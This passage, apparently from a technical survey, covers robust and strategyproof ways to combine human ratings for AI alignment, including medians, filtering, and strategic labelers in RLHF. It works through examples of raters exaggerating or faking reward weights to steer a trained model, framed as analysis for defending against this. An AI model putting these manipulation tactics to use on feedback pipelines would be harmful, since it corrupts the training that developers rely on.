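The trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops a fixed share of the ratings from each end of each score and averages the rest. With normal errors, its efficiency is about 94% if we drop a tenth from each end, and 84% if we drop a quarter. In the five-rater example with the fifth rater at (0,0), dropping the highest and lowest rating of each score gives (6.67,6.67), very close to the geometric median. But the trimmed mean withstands only as many bad raters as it drops from one end. If two of the five report −1000, trimming removes only one of those ratings, and the result is about −330.

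Anyone who uses a trimmed mean therefore has to guess the share of bad raters in advance. Acharya and colleagues point out that trimming too little lets the bias back in, while trimming too much discards good ratings.

Trimming whole raters instead of single scores is riskier than it looks. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) reports that various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have a breakdown point of at most $1/(d+1)$. That is a third of the raters with two scores, and a sixth with five. Bad raters can distort the estimates of centre and spread that these methods use to identify outliers.

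All these efficiencies depend on errors being symmetrical. If errors are lopsided, the medians and the mean estimate different points, and adding raters won't make them agree. Minsker analyses a method for estimating the mean while limiting the effect of outliers. It splits the raters at random into groups, takes the mean of each group, and then takes the geometric median of those means. Averaging removes much of the lopsidedness, and the geometric median protects against groups whose means are far off. Minsker's error bound holds with 99% confidence using at most 17 groups, and requires only that the ratings have a finite variance.

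One bad rater is enough to spoil a group, so when 100 raters are split into 17 groups, the grouped geometric median withstands 8 bad raters, while the plain version withstands 49. Acharya and colleagues recommend the plain version for panels of up to five judges, which are too small to divide.

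## Ratings with many scores: where the comparison with a map fails

A map has two dimensions, a mile is the same length in every direction, and somebody usually lives near the centre. The scores in a rating have no common unit, so rescaling one of them can move the geometric median. As the number of scores $d$ grows, fewer raters are near the centre, and the same share of bad raters can distort the combined rating more.

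Suppose an answer deserves a certain score vector, the true vector, and each honest rater reports it with an independent, normally distributed error on every score. The errors all have a standard deviation of 1, so a distance of 1 is the size of a typical error on one score.

### Nobody is near the centre

A rater's squared distance from the true vector is the sum of $d$ squared errors, each of which averages 1. The sum averages $d$, so a typical rater is about $\sqrt{d}$ away.

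| Number of scores | Typical distance from the true vector | Raters within a distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 68% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.02% |

With 100 scores, the typical distance from the centre is 10, and about 95% of raters are between 8.6 and 11.4 away. Ratings are still densest at the centre, but there is so much more space further out that almost all raters are far from it. Any two raters are about 14 apart, so each is closer to the centre than to any other rater.

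The US Air Force ran into this problem with body sizes. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, took the measurements of 4,063 airmen and picked ten that matter for clothing. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covers roughly the middle 25 to 30% of men. Of these airmen, 1,055 were of average height, 302 of those also had an average chest, and 143 of those also had average sleeve length. As Daniels added the other seven measurements, the count fell to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3, 2 and finally 0. He also looked at 100 measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population.

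Whether an empty centre matters depends on why the raters differ. If they are all estimating the same true vector, it does no harm. The mean of $N$ honest raters is typically $\sqrt{d/N}$ from the truth, so with 100 scores and ten raters it is about 3.2 away, while each rater is about 10 away. But if the raters differ in taste, the centre matches nobody's taste. Daniels advised engineers to design for a range of sizes rather than the average, since half the men would have to stoop in a doorway built for the average height.

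### Every rater is a corner

On a map, only a few remote places are corners of the convex hull, and most people live well inside it. With $d$ scores and at most $d+1$ raters, every rater is at a corner unless some of the points coincide or line up. Three raters who each give two scores form a triangle, and four raters who each give three scores form a pyramid. HelpSteer2 had small panels and five scores, so usually no rater was inside the hull.

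Adding raters doesn't help much when there are many scores. Suppose 10,000 raters each give 100 scores. A given rater is about 10 from the centre. Along the line from the centre to that rater, the others' positions are normally distributed, and the furthest is only at about 4. A flat cut at a distance of 5 therefore separates this rater from all the others, which makes the rater a corner. Almost every other rater is a corner for the same reason, so being a corner doesn't indicate an extreme opinion.

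With many scores, it also matters less that the mean and the geometric median always stay inside the hull. With $d$ raters or fewer, the hull is flat, like a paper triangle in a room, and the true vector almost never lies in it. If errors are symmetrical, it takes $2d$ raters for the hull to have an even chance of containing the true vector.

### No point is in the middle from every side

The median of a single score has at least half the raters on each side, counting those exactly at the median. With two scores, we could look for a point where every line through it has at least half the raters on each side, but there may be no such point. If three raters are at the corners of a triangle, we can draw a line through any point inside the triangle that leaves only one rater on one side.

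The centerpoint theorem gives a weaker guarantee. There is always a point with at least a share $1/(d+1)$ of the raters on each side of every cut through it. That is half the raters for one score, a third for two, a sixth for five and less than 1% for 100. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) credits the result to Rado in 1947 and notes that one can prove it with Helly's theorem:

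1. Consider every half of the space, on one side of some cut, that contains more than a share $d/(d+1)$ of the raters. Each of these halves leaves out less than $1/(d+1)$ of them.
2. Any $d+1$ of these halves together leave out less than everybody, so at least one rater is in all $d+1$.
3. Helly's theorem states that if every $d+1$ sets in a collection of convex sets share a point, then all of them do. So some point is in every one of these halves.
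4. If a cut through that point had less than $1/(d+1)$ of the raters on one side, the other side would contain one of the large halves, and the point would be outside it. This contradicts step 3.

The guarantee can't be improved. If the raters form $d+1$ equal camps at the corners of a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, a cut through any point can leave only one camp on one side. A large panel does much better when opinion is symmetrical around a centre, as with the normal errors above, because every cut through the centre then has nearly half the raters on each side. With six raters and five scores, the theorem guarantees only one rater on each side, and any point in the hull already meets that condition.

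### Every centre can lose a vote

When each rater gives a single score and the number of raters is odd, they can choose a centre by voting between possible centres, with each rater preferring the one closer to their own score. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median then beats every other centre, as Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*.

With more scores, a tiny step in any direction pleases everyone on that side of the centre, so a centre is safe from defeat only if no cut through it leaves a majority on one side. Charles Plott showed in 1967 how rarely this happens. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) gives his condition as follows: if at most one voter is at the point, all the others must form pairs in exactly opposite directions from it.

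The original five raters meet this condition. One is at (7,7), and the other four are directly opposite each other in pairs, so no point can beat (7,7). After the fifth rater switches to (0,0), every point can lose to another:

| Centre | Loses to | Raters who prefer the winner |
|---|---|---|
| (7,7) | (6.7,6.7) | (6,7), (7,6), (0,0) |
| (6.7,6.7) | (7,6.7) | (8,7), (7,6), (7,8) |
| (7,6.7) | (7,7) | (6,7), (8,7), (7,8) |

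Each vote is three to two, and after three votes the panel is back where it started. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that when every point loses a majority vote to some other point, and voters prefer points closer to their own, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore get any result, even one far outside the range of the voters' opinions. McKelvey (1979) extended this to preferences that don't depend on distance in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*.

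Voting is less chaotic in practice. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a vote towards the middle than away from it, so plausible votes will probably end in the central area. Safe points are also less rare in rating data than in theory, because raters often give identical whole-number scores. If two of five raters give the same scores, their point is safe unless the other three are all on one side of it.

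Requiring a larger majority also helps. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which no rival can win 64% of the vote against the mean, in any number of dimensions. Roughly, opinion has to form a single hump, without separate camps. This favours the mean, but the result applies to large populations, not to panels of five. In general, a developer can't defend a centre by saying that most raters prefer it to the alternatives.

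### What 10% of bad raters can do

Now suppose that 10% of a very large panel are bad raters, all far off in the same direction. Each centre moves as follows:

| Number of scores | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 1.12 |

The coordinate-wise median moves furthest when the bad raters overstate every score. The new median $m$ of each score then has half of all the ratings below it, and these all come from the honest 90%. If $\Phi(m)$ is the share of honest ratings below $m$, then $0.9 \times \Phi(m) = 0.5$, which gives $m = 0.14$. The error is the same on each of the $d$ scores, so by Pythagoras the median moves a total distance of $0.14\sqrt{d}$.

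The geometric median moves further because the honest raters' combined pull weakens. Each rater pulls it with a force of one. When it is a distance $s$ from the truth, the honest raters are about $\sqrt{d}$ away in many different directions, so most of their pull is sideways and cancels. On average, only about $s/\sqrt{d}$ of each honest rater's pull points back towards the truth. The bad raters all pull the same way at full strength, so the forces balance when $0.9\,s/\sqrt{d} = 0.1$, or $s = \sqrt{d}/9$.

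The geometric median moves a shorter distance in the table, but bad raters can concentrate that movement on a single score. If each rating has 100 scores and they exaggerate only safety, the geometric median's safety score moves by 1.12, while the coordinate-wise median's moves by 0.14. Adding 99 unrelated questions to a rubric therefore lets bad raters move the geometric median's safety score about eight times as far.

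With 100 scores, the bad raters can shift the result while staying at a distance of 10, the same as the honest raters, as long as they all go in the same direction. The mean then moves by $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, less than either median moves. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that removing distant raters doesn't help here, since it would remove honest raters too.

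Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, simulated this kind of attack with a tight cluster of bad points at the honest points' typical distance. Both medians did about as badly as the mean, and seemed to do worse than it when a large share of the points were bad.

In small panels, honest errors matter more than any of this. With $N$ raters, these errors move the mean by about $\sqrt{d/N}$, which is more than $\sqrt{d}/9$ until $N$ reaches about 81. Over many answers, though, they average out.

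### The Tukey median

Even with unlimited raters, no method can remove the bad raters' influence completely. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the worst-case error is at least proportional to the share of bad raters. It doesn't have to grow with the number of scores, however, and the Tukey median avoids that growth by checking every direction:

1. Take a candidate centre and make a flat cut through it.
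2. Count the share of raters on each side, including those on the cut.
3. Repeat for cuts at every angle. The smallest share is the candidate's depth.
4. Choose the candidate with the greatest depth.

In the example with 10% bad raters, the true vector has a depth of at least 45%, because every cut through it has half of the honest 90% on each side. If a candidate is more than 0.28 away, we can cut through the candidate at right angles to the line from the true vector, and the honest raters on the far side make up less than 35% of the panel. Even with all the bad raters there, that side has less than 45%, so the candidate is less deep than the true vector and can't be the Tukey median. The Tukey median is therefore never more than 0.28 from the truth, however many scores there are. With two scores, this is no improvement on the other medians, which moved by about 0.2.

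The Tukey median also avoids some of the problems described earlier. *Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth* (2019) notes that it doesn't rely on distances, and that stretching or recombining the scores doesn't change which point is the Tukey median.

The drawback is computation time. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, explains that finding the Tukey median is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of scores grows. Even a point that only meets the centerpoint guarantee is slow to find when there are many scores. According to *Centerpoints with Few Radon Points* (2026), known methods take linear time for two scores, but in general their running time is the number of raters raised to a power that grows with $d$. Faster methods guarantee less depth. For a long time the best of them guaranteed a share of raters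 on the order of $1/d^2$ on each side, and newer ones come close to $1/d$.

In small panels the Tukey median is easy to find but useless. With six raters and five scores, every point in the hull usually has a depth of exactly one rater, so they all tie for the median. Diakonikolas and Kane say a good guarantee needs roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ raters, up to a constant factor, where $d$ is the number of scores and $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad raters. With 10% bad raters, that is about 500 raters for five scores and 10,000 for 100 scores.

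### Filtering by unusual spread

In 2016 two groups found fast methods that largely avoid the $\sqrt{d}$ growth. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, introduced a method called filtering. It looks for directions in which the raters are more spread out than honest raters would be:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of all the ratings.
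2. Find the direction in which the ratings have the largest variance. This is the matrix's top eigenvector.
3. If that variance is about what honest raters would produce, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, line the raters up along that direction and remove those at the extremes, where there are more people than honest error can explain.
5. Start again with the remaining raters.

Suppose the bad 10% are all at one point, at a distance of 10 from the truth, which looks normal. Honest raters have a variance of 1 in every direction, but along the line towards the bad raters the whole panel has a variance of $0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10^2 = 9.9$. Almost all the honest raters are within 3 of the truth on that line, so the bad raters at 10 are easy to remove.

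Bad raters who avoid detection can't do much harm. For a share $\varepsilon$ of the raters to move the mean by $\delta$, their ratings must average about $\delta/\varepsilon$ away from it in that direction, which adds at least $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance. With 10% bad raters, a shift of 1 adds about 10 to the variance. If no direction has excess variance above 0.1, the remaining shift is about 0.1. The filter can miss some bad raters and remove some honest ones, as long as it removes more bad raters than honest ones.

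*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives another method. It first removes extreme outliers or reduces their weight, then finds the half of the directions in which the ratings vary least. Bad raters can't have moved the mean much in those directions, so the method uses the mean there. It repeats this with the other half until only one or two directions are left, and takes a median in those. The error grows with $\sqrt{\log d}$, which is about 2.1 for 100 scores, compared with 10 for $\sqrt{d}$.

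These methods are fast enough to use. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports a version of filtering that works in hundreds of dimensions, and Anderson and Phillips's filter took 0.2 seconds on a laptop for 500 points with 500 numbers each.

The bigger obstacle is that, in theory, filtering also needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ raters. Anderson and Phillips tested far smaller groups, with 500 scores and 10% bad raters. The table shows each method's distance from the truth. The last row shows the error to expect from averaging only the honest raters.

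| Method | 500 raters | 200 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Standard filter | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Corrected filter | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Honest raters only | 1.05 | 1.67 |

The standard filter was over five times worse than not filtering at all. When there are as many scores as raters, some direction has a variance of about 4 by chance, even if everyone is honest. The filter treats this variance as a sign of an attack and keeps removing honest raters. Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold to $(1 + \sqrt{d/N} + 10/\sqrt{N})^2$, which allows for chance, and the filter then did almost as well as removing exactly the bad raters.

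So filtering can work with far fewer raters than the theory requires, but 200 is still a large panel. With ten raters and five scores, the corrected threshold is about 24. To exceed it, a single bad rater would have to be about 16 standard deviations from the others, which is impossible on most rating scales.

Adding model judges won't solve this if they share the same errors. Acharya and colleagues calculate that $N$ judges whose errors have a correlation of $\gamma$ are equivalent to only $N/(1+(N-1)\gamma)$ independent judges, which is never more than $1/\gamma$. They conclude that panels with typical correlations gain little beyond two or three judges. Their guarantee for the geometric median is worse than the best possible by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 2.2 for a rubric with five scores.

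Filtering also requires knowing how much honest raters vary in each direction. If some are strict on everything and others lenient, the direction from strict to lenient will have the largest variance, and the filter may remove the strict raters.

### Do correlated scores solve the problem?

Real scores are rarely independent, so 100 of them could arguably behave like three or four. This is right at least in the extreme case where each rater gives the same number on all 100 scores. The points then lie on one line, and the ordinary median has half of them on each side. Bad raters can still move it a distance of 1.4, but only because the distance combines the same error of 0.14 across all 100 scores.

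Moderate correlation helps much less. Suppose every pair of the 100 scores has a correlation of 0.5. One common measure of the effective number of dimensions is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the covariance matrix's principal directions. It falls from 100 with no correlation to about 4. But half of each score's variance is not shared with the other scores, and this unshared part alone puts practically every rater about 7 or more from the centre.

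Correlation between the scores hardly helps the medians either. It doesn't change any single column of ratings, so if 10% of raters are bad, they can still move the coordinate-wise median by 1.4. They can move the geometric median by 1.0 to 1.4, depending on the direction, compared with 1.1 when the scores were independent.

Measuring how far raters are from the centre is therefore better than counting scores or effective dimensions. Anderson and Phillips note that the mean's expected squared error depends on the total variance divided by the number of raters, whatever $d$ is. The geometric median behaves similarly. In these examples with 100 scores, when 10% of raters are bad, they move it by between a tenth and a seventh of the honest raters' typical distance from the centre.

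Body measurements are correlated too. Daniels's counts for each measurement imply that, if the ten had been independent, about 6 men would have been left after five steps and 0.05 after nine, but he had 28 and 2. Correlation multiplied the number of men who were average on nine measurements by about 40, and still no man was average on all ten.

The problem is greatest for score vectors that an analyst has fitted to raters' choices. With LLaMA's 4,096 features and independent errors, if 10% of raters are bad, they could move the geometric median by about 7 times the typical error on one weight. Describing each rater by weights on five shared reward functions instead reduces this to about 0.26 times, but loses any view that those five functions can't express.

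## Raters who exaggerate to move the result

A strategic rater wants the centre to be near their own view, and misreports only if that brings it closer. This makes them more predictable than a careless rater or a vandal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators start to behave this way once they understand how developers combine their answers, and calls this a distinctive feature of alignment. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can bring the centre closer to their own view by misreporting, whatever the others report.

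### Steering the mean

On a scale without limits, one of $N$ raters can put the mean exactly where they want it. To get a mean of $t$, the rater reports $Nt$ minus the sum of the other raters' vectors.

Suppose the fifth rater in the five-rater example thinks the answer deserves (5,5). The other four raters' scores add up to 28 on each attribute, so an honest report gives a mean of 33/5 = 6.6. To bring the mean down to 5, the rater would have to report 25 − 28 = −3 on each attribute. The scale runs from 0 to 10, so the best available lie is (0,0), which gives a mean of 5.6.

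| Centre | After the honest report (5,5) | After the report (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (6.6,6.6) | (5.6,5.6) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (7,7) | (7,7) |
| Geometric median | (6.69,6.69) | (6.69,6.69) |

The lie moves the mean one point closer to the rater's true rating on each attribute but changes neither median. The coordinate-wise median stays the same because the rater's rank on each attribute does, and the geometric median stays the same because the rater's ratings still lie in the same direction from it. No other lie would help this rater with the geometric median, though a lie can help in other panels.

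Other raters can exaggerate too. The five honest views on helpfulness are 6, 8, 7, 7 and 5. If each rater gives the report that brings the mean as close as possible to their honest view, given the other reports, the three whose views are above 6 report 10, the other two report 0, and the mean is 6. The honest views all lie between 5 and 8, but anyone who saw only the ratings would think the panel was deeply divided.

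Raters who give comparisons instead of ratings also have a reason to misreport, because they can shift the Borda count behind ordinary reward models in their favor. In the earlier Borda example, three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B wins with an average win rate of 0.7. If two of the three who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 0.5 and A wins with 0.6.

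### Why the median of one score is strategyproof

Suppose the median is above the value you want. Your honest report is already below the median, so lowering it changes nothing. Raising it also changes nothing until it passes the median, and then it can only push the median up, further from what you want. The same argument works in reverse if the median is below the value you want.

This requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has a favourite value and, on either side of it, likes values less the further away they are. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that the argument also works for the lowest score or any other fixed position in the sorted scores.

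*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes all the strategyproof rules that use only each rater's favourite value, treat raters alike, and never pick a value when another would suit everybody better. With $N$ raters, these are exactly the rules that add $N-1$ fixed votes to the raters' reports and take the median of the whole list. For five raters on a scale from 0 to 10, fixed votes at 0, 0, 10 and 10 give the ordinary median of the reports, and four fixed votes at 0 give the lowest report.

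Adding fixed votes at 2, 4, 6 and 8 to the ratings and then taking the median gives a compromise between the ordinary median and the mean. With the honest views above, the full list is 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, and its median is 6. The mean was also 6 when everybody exaggerated, and the two methods always agree in this way, because each gives the value that equals twice the number of raters who want a higher one. A developer who would accept the mean of exaggerated ratings can therefore get the same result from honest ratings by using the median with these fixed votes.

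### When this carries over to several scores

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if moving one score closer to a rater's view always pleases that rater, whatever the other scores are. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) states more generally that, if preferences are separable, a rule that is strategyproof on each score is strategyproof overall. A rater who judges results by their straight-line distance from their own view meets this condition, because the squared distance is a sum with one term for each score, and so does a rater who cares three times as much about safety as about tone.

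Without that condition, the guarantee fails. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 5 for helpfulness and 5 for correctness, but cares mainly that its total is 10, because the developers rank answers by their totals. The other two raters report 7 and 9 for helpfulness, and 2 and 6 for correctness. If the rater reports honestly, the medians are 7 and 5, for a total of 12. The rater can't lower the helpfulness median below 7, but can report 3 for correctness, which lowers the correctness median to 3 and the total to 10.

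Groups can also gain by colluding. In the earlier example, where three raters each put all their weight on a different attribute, the coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0), at a distance of 1 from each rater's true ratings. If they agree to report (1/3,1/3,1/3), the median moves there and that distance falls to 0.82.

Switching to another rule would not avoid these problems. *Mechanism Design for Connecting Regions Under Disruptions* (2026) relies on an older result that, when preferences are single-peaked in several dimensions, the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike take the median of each score separately, with or without added fixed votes.

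### The cost in total distance

The coordinate-wise median's total straight-line distance to the raters can exceed the minimum, and an earlier section showed that with two scores the excess is at most 41%. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, found the exact worst case for an odd number $N$ of raters. The total is at most

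$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\sqrt{N^2+1}}{N+1}$$

times the minimum, which is 1.12 for three raters, 1.20 for five and 1.29 for ten or so, approaching 1.41 as the panel grows.

The worst case for three raters has ratings such as (1,5), (9,5) and (5,7). The coordinate-wise median is (5,5), and its total distance to the ratings is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. The geometric median is (5,7), with a total distance of 8.94.

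To find the worst case, Goel and Hann-Caruthers move raters straight towards the geometric median, as long as this leaves the coordinate-wise median in place. Each move lowers the minimum total by the full distance moved and the coordinate-wise median's total by at most that much, so the ratio of the second total to the first cannot fall. After enough of these moves, only a few simple arrangements remain to check.

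They also prove that no other strategyproof rule that treats raters alike and doesn't use chance has a better worst case. Rules that use chance can do better in large panels. The randomly rotated axes described earlier have a limit of 1.27 on average. They remain strategyproof for raters who care about straight-line distance, because raters can't influence the choice of axes. Meir showed that with $d$ scores, the ratio for fixed axes is at most $\sqrt{d}$, or 2.24 for five scores.

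### How to gain from the geometric median

The geometric median isn't strategyproof, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues show with three raters. To put numbers on their example, suppose one rater is at (0,0), another is extremely far to the right, and the third's true preference is (0,4).

With three raters, the pulls on the centre must be 120 degrees apart. The distant rater always pulls to the right, so the centre must lie on the line that rises from (0,0) at 60 degrees. If the third rater honestly reports (0,4), the centre is at (1.15,2), which is 2.31 from that rater's view. By reporting (0,6) instead, the third rater can move the centre to (1.73,3), the point on the line nearest to (0,4), at a distance of 2. The honest result is therefore about 15% further from the rater's view than the dishonest one.

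El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the gain from lying by this ratio and prove that it has no fixed upper limit. The large gains occur when the other raters disagree widely on one score and hardly at all on the rest. Suppose they are far apart on safety but nearly agree on tone. Most of their ratings are then almost directly along the safety axis from the centre. Moving the centre a little along that axis barely changes the direction of their pulls, so they offer little resistance, whereas moving it a little on tone turns many of the pulls against the move.

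A rater who wants to change both scores therefore gains more by exaggerating on safety than on tone, because the same pull moves the centre much further on safety.

Raters gain the most from lying only when their honest view is in a very precise spot, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues think that strong incentives to lie will be unusual. They also warn that if everyone exaggerates on the polarised score, the reports will spread out even more along it, which increases the reward for exaggerating.

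### A limit for large panels

In large panels, the gain from exaggerating is limited. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the other raters' views are independent draws from a smooth distribution over at least five scores. As the panel grows, the points one rater can move the centre to form an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened ball. An honest rater pulls the centre towards their own view, but the best reachable point may lie in a somewhat different direction. The gain is one divided by the cosine of the angle between these two directions.

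If the panel resists movement $\Lambda$ times as strongly in its stiffest direction as in its softest, the gain is at most

$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}}$$

This equals 1, meaning no gain, if the resistance is the same in all directions. It is 1.25 for $\Lambda = 4$ and 5.05 for $\Lambda = 100$.

They also simulated a panel with two normally distributed scores, in which strategic raters held 1% of the votes. The gain grew as the two spreads became more unequal, but was only about 15% when one spread was 40 times the other, where the formula allows about 26%. They used a rule of thumb to choose which view to test, so the simulation may have missed larger gains.

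Raters have a stronger incentive to exaggerate if they care most about the polarised score. Caring three times as much about it multiplies $\Lambda$ by nine, which raises the limit from 1.25 to 3.08 in the example with $\Lambda = 4$. Such preferences seem likely, since people often disagree most about what matters most to them.

### The skewed geometric median

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose to fix this with the skewed geometric median, which rescales the scores, takes their geometric median and converts the result back. Stretching the polarised score makes the median harder to move along that score. With the right stretch and a large panel, the median is equally hard to move in every direction that matters to a rater, so raters no longer gain by lying.

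Dividing each score by its spread, which an earlier section considered for choosing scales, does the opposite. Suppose views on two scores are normally distributed and vary three times as much on one as on the other. The limit on the gain from exaggerating is about 1.04 on the original scales, but dividing by the spread raises it to 1.67 for raters who still care equally about a point on either original scale.

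The right stretch depends on how much a rater cares about each score, so a single stretch can't suit raters with different priorities. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also leave open whether a suitable stretch always exists and how to compute it.

### One strategic labeler in RLHF

In the RLHF setting of Kleine Buening and colleagues, each of $k$ labelers judges a fixed set of $n$ pairs of answers, and the developers want to maximise the labelers' average utility. A strategic labeler chooses answers as if their own reward weights were different.

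A single strategic labeler can ruin the result. A version of their example has five labelers and three features of an answer: accuracy, mentions of a certain charity, and exclamation marks. Four labelers care only about accuracy and the fifth cares only about the charity, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about exclamation marks.

| | Accuracy | Charity | Exclamation marks | True total utility |
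|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 39.6 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |

With honest labels, the system learns to give answer A. But the fifth labeler can choose answers as if they gave exclamation marks a weight of 4 and cared about nothing else. Answer B then appears to be worth 40 in total, so the system learns to give B. The fifth labeler gains 0.1 and the other four lose everything. A tight cap on the weights would stop this particular attack, because the fifth labeler has to fake a weight as large as the other four labelers' combined.

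Protecting the worst-off labeler instead of maximising the average doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose answer A has features (0.5,0.5) and answer B has (0.75,0). Labeler 1 has weights (1,0) and labeler 2 has (0.5,0.5). Answer A gives both labelers a utility of 0.5, while B gives them 0.75 and 0.375, so a method that maximises the lowest utility chooses A. If labeler 1 pretends to have weights (1,−1), A appears to give that labeler a utility of 0. The method then chooses B, and labeler 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

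### Why strategyproof training can be so costly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method with $k$ labelers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility.

The proof treats training as an election. If each answer has its own feature, a labeler's weights can express any ranking of the answers, so a strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when voters may have any ranking and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides the winner.

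A dictator can be very bad for everyone else. If the dictator values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine labelers value A at 0 and B at 1, the dictator picks A. The total utility is then 1, when B would have given 9.99. Strategyproof rules that use chance are mixtures of dictatorships and rules that can choose only between two fixed answers, and with enough answers these mixtures do no better in the worst case.

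This theorem assumes that people can rank the scores in any order, so it doesn't apply to the median when preferences are single-peaked. Someone with single-peaked preferences whose favourite score is 2, for example, can't prefer 9 to 5.

### The pessimistic median

To get around the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and that the developers can set the average level of each feature independently, anywhere within a fixed range. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes a coordinate-wise median of the labelers' weights ("MLE" stands for maximum likelihood estimate):

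1. Fit reward weights to each labeler's choices.
2. Draw a region around each labeler's fitted weights that very probably contains the weights behind those choices.
3. Pick one point from each region and take their coordinate-wise median. Collect all the medians that one can get in this way.
4. Score each possible way for the system to behave by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
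5. Train the system to behave in the way that has the highest score.

With unlimited data the regions shrink to points, and the method is exactly strategyproof. Because the features are independent, the best system maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the signs of the medians matter, so the method is in effect a majority vote on each feature. A labeler who wants more of a feature can only vote for more, so exaggerating how much they want it doesn't change the result.

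With limited data, errors in the fit can flip the sign of a median, which leaves some room for manipulation. The gain from manipulation is at most on the order of $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons from each labeler, and $\kappa$ grows as the labeler's comparisons cover less of what the system might do. With LLaMA's 4,096 features and 40 comparisons per labeler, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 10, so the bound is too loose to guarantee much. It is more useful with a handful of features and hundreds of comparisons.

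Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the average utility falls short of the best possible. Ignoring coverage and logarithmic factors, the bound is on the order of $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$. More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each labeler has to judge four times as many pairs to keep the second term from growing.

The first term relies on the median of the labelers' weights approaching their mean as the panel grows. This happens if opinions are symmetrical, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labelers slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% like it a lot, with a weight of 1. The mean weight is 0.34, so the feature raises average utility, but the median is −0.1 however many labelers there are, and the method would remove the feature. The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful, since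 an answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible.

### Letting chance decide

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and asks which rules would be strategyproof if labelers reported their weights directly, so that the weights didn't have to be estimated. One strategyproof option is to settle each choice between two answers by majority vote. Another is a random dictatorship, which picks a labeler by lottery and does what that person wants. A labeler's report matters only if the lottery picks them, and in that case an honest report gets them exactly what they want.

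Ordinary RLHF is close to such a lottery. If the training questions resemble those the system will face in use, each labeler fares as well under the trained system as if it answered every question by picking a labeler at random and copying their choice. This is strategyproof when labelers choose without noise. The Borda example above had a different result because the system there always gave the answer with the highest reward, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a system that picks between two answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the gap in reward.

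A random dictatorship can still be arbitrarily worse than the best rule. This happens when a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, so the lottery usually picks someone who hardly cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot choices came from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. In all four tests, it lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. But it left some people worse off than if the system had chosen an option at random, as did ordinary RLHF and the rule that maximises total welfare.

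### Rewarding accuracy

Some raters want influence or pay more than they want a particular result. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider labelers who want as much weight as possible in a weighted average over many rounds. In each round, a labeler reports the probability that one answer is better than another. The developers later learn which was in fact better, and multiply the labeler's weight by

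$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{average squared error})$$

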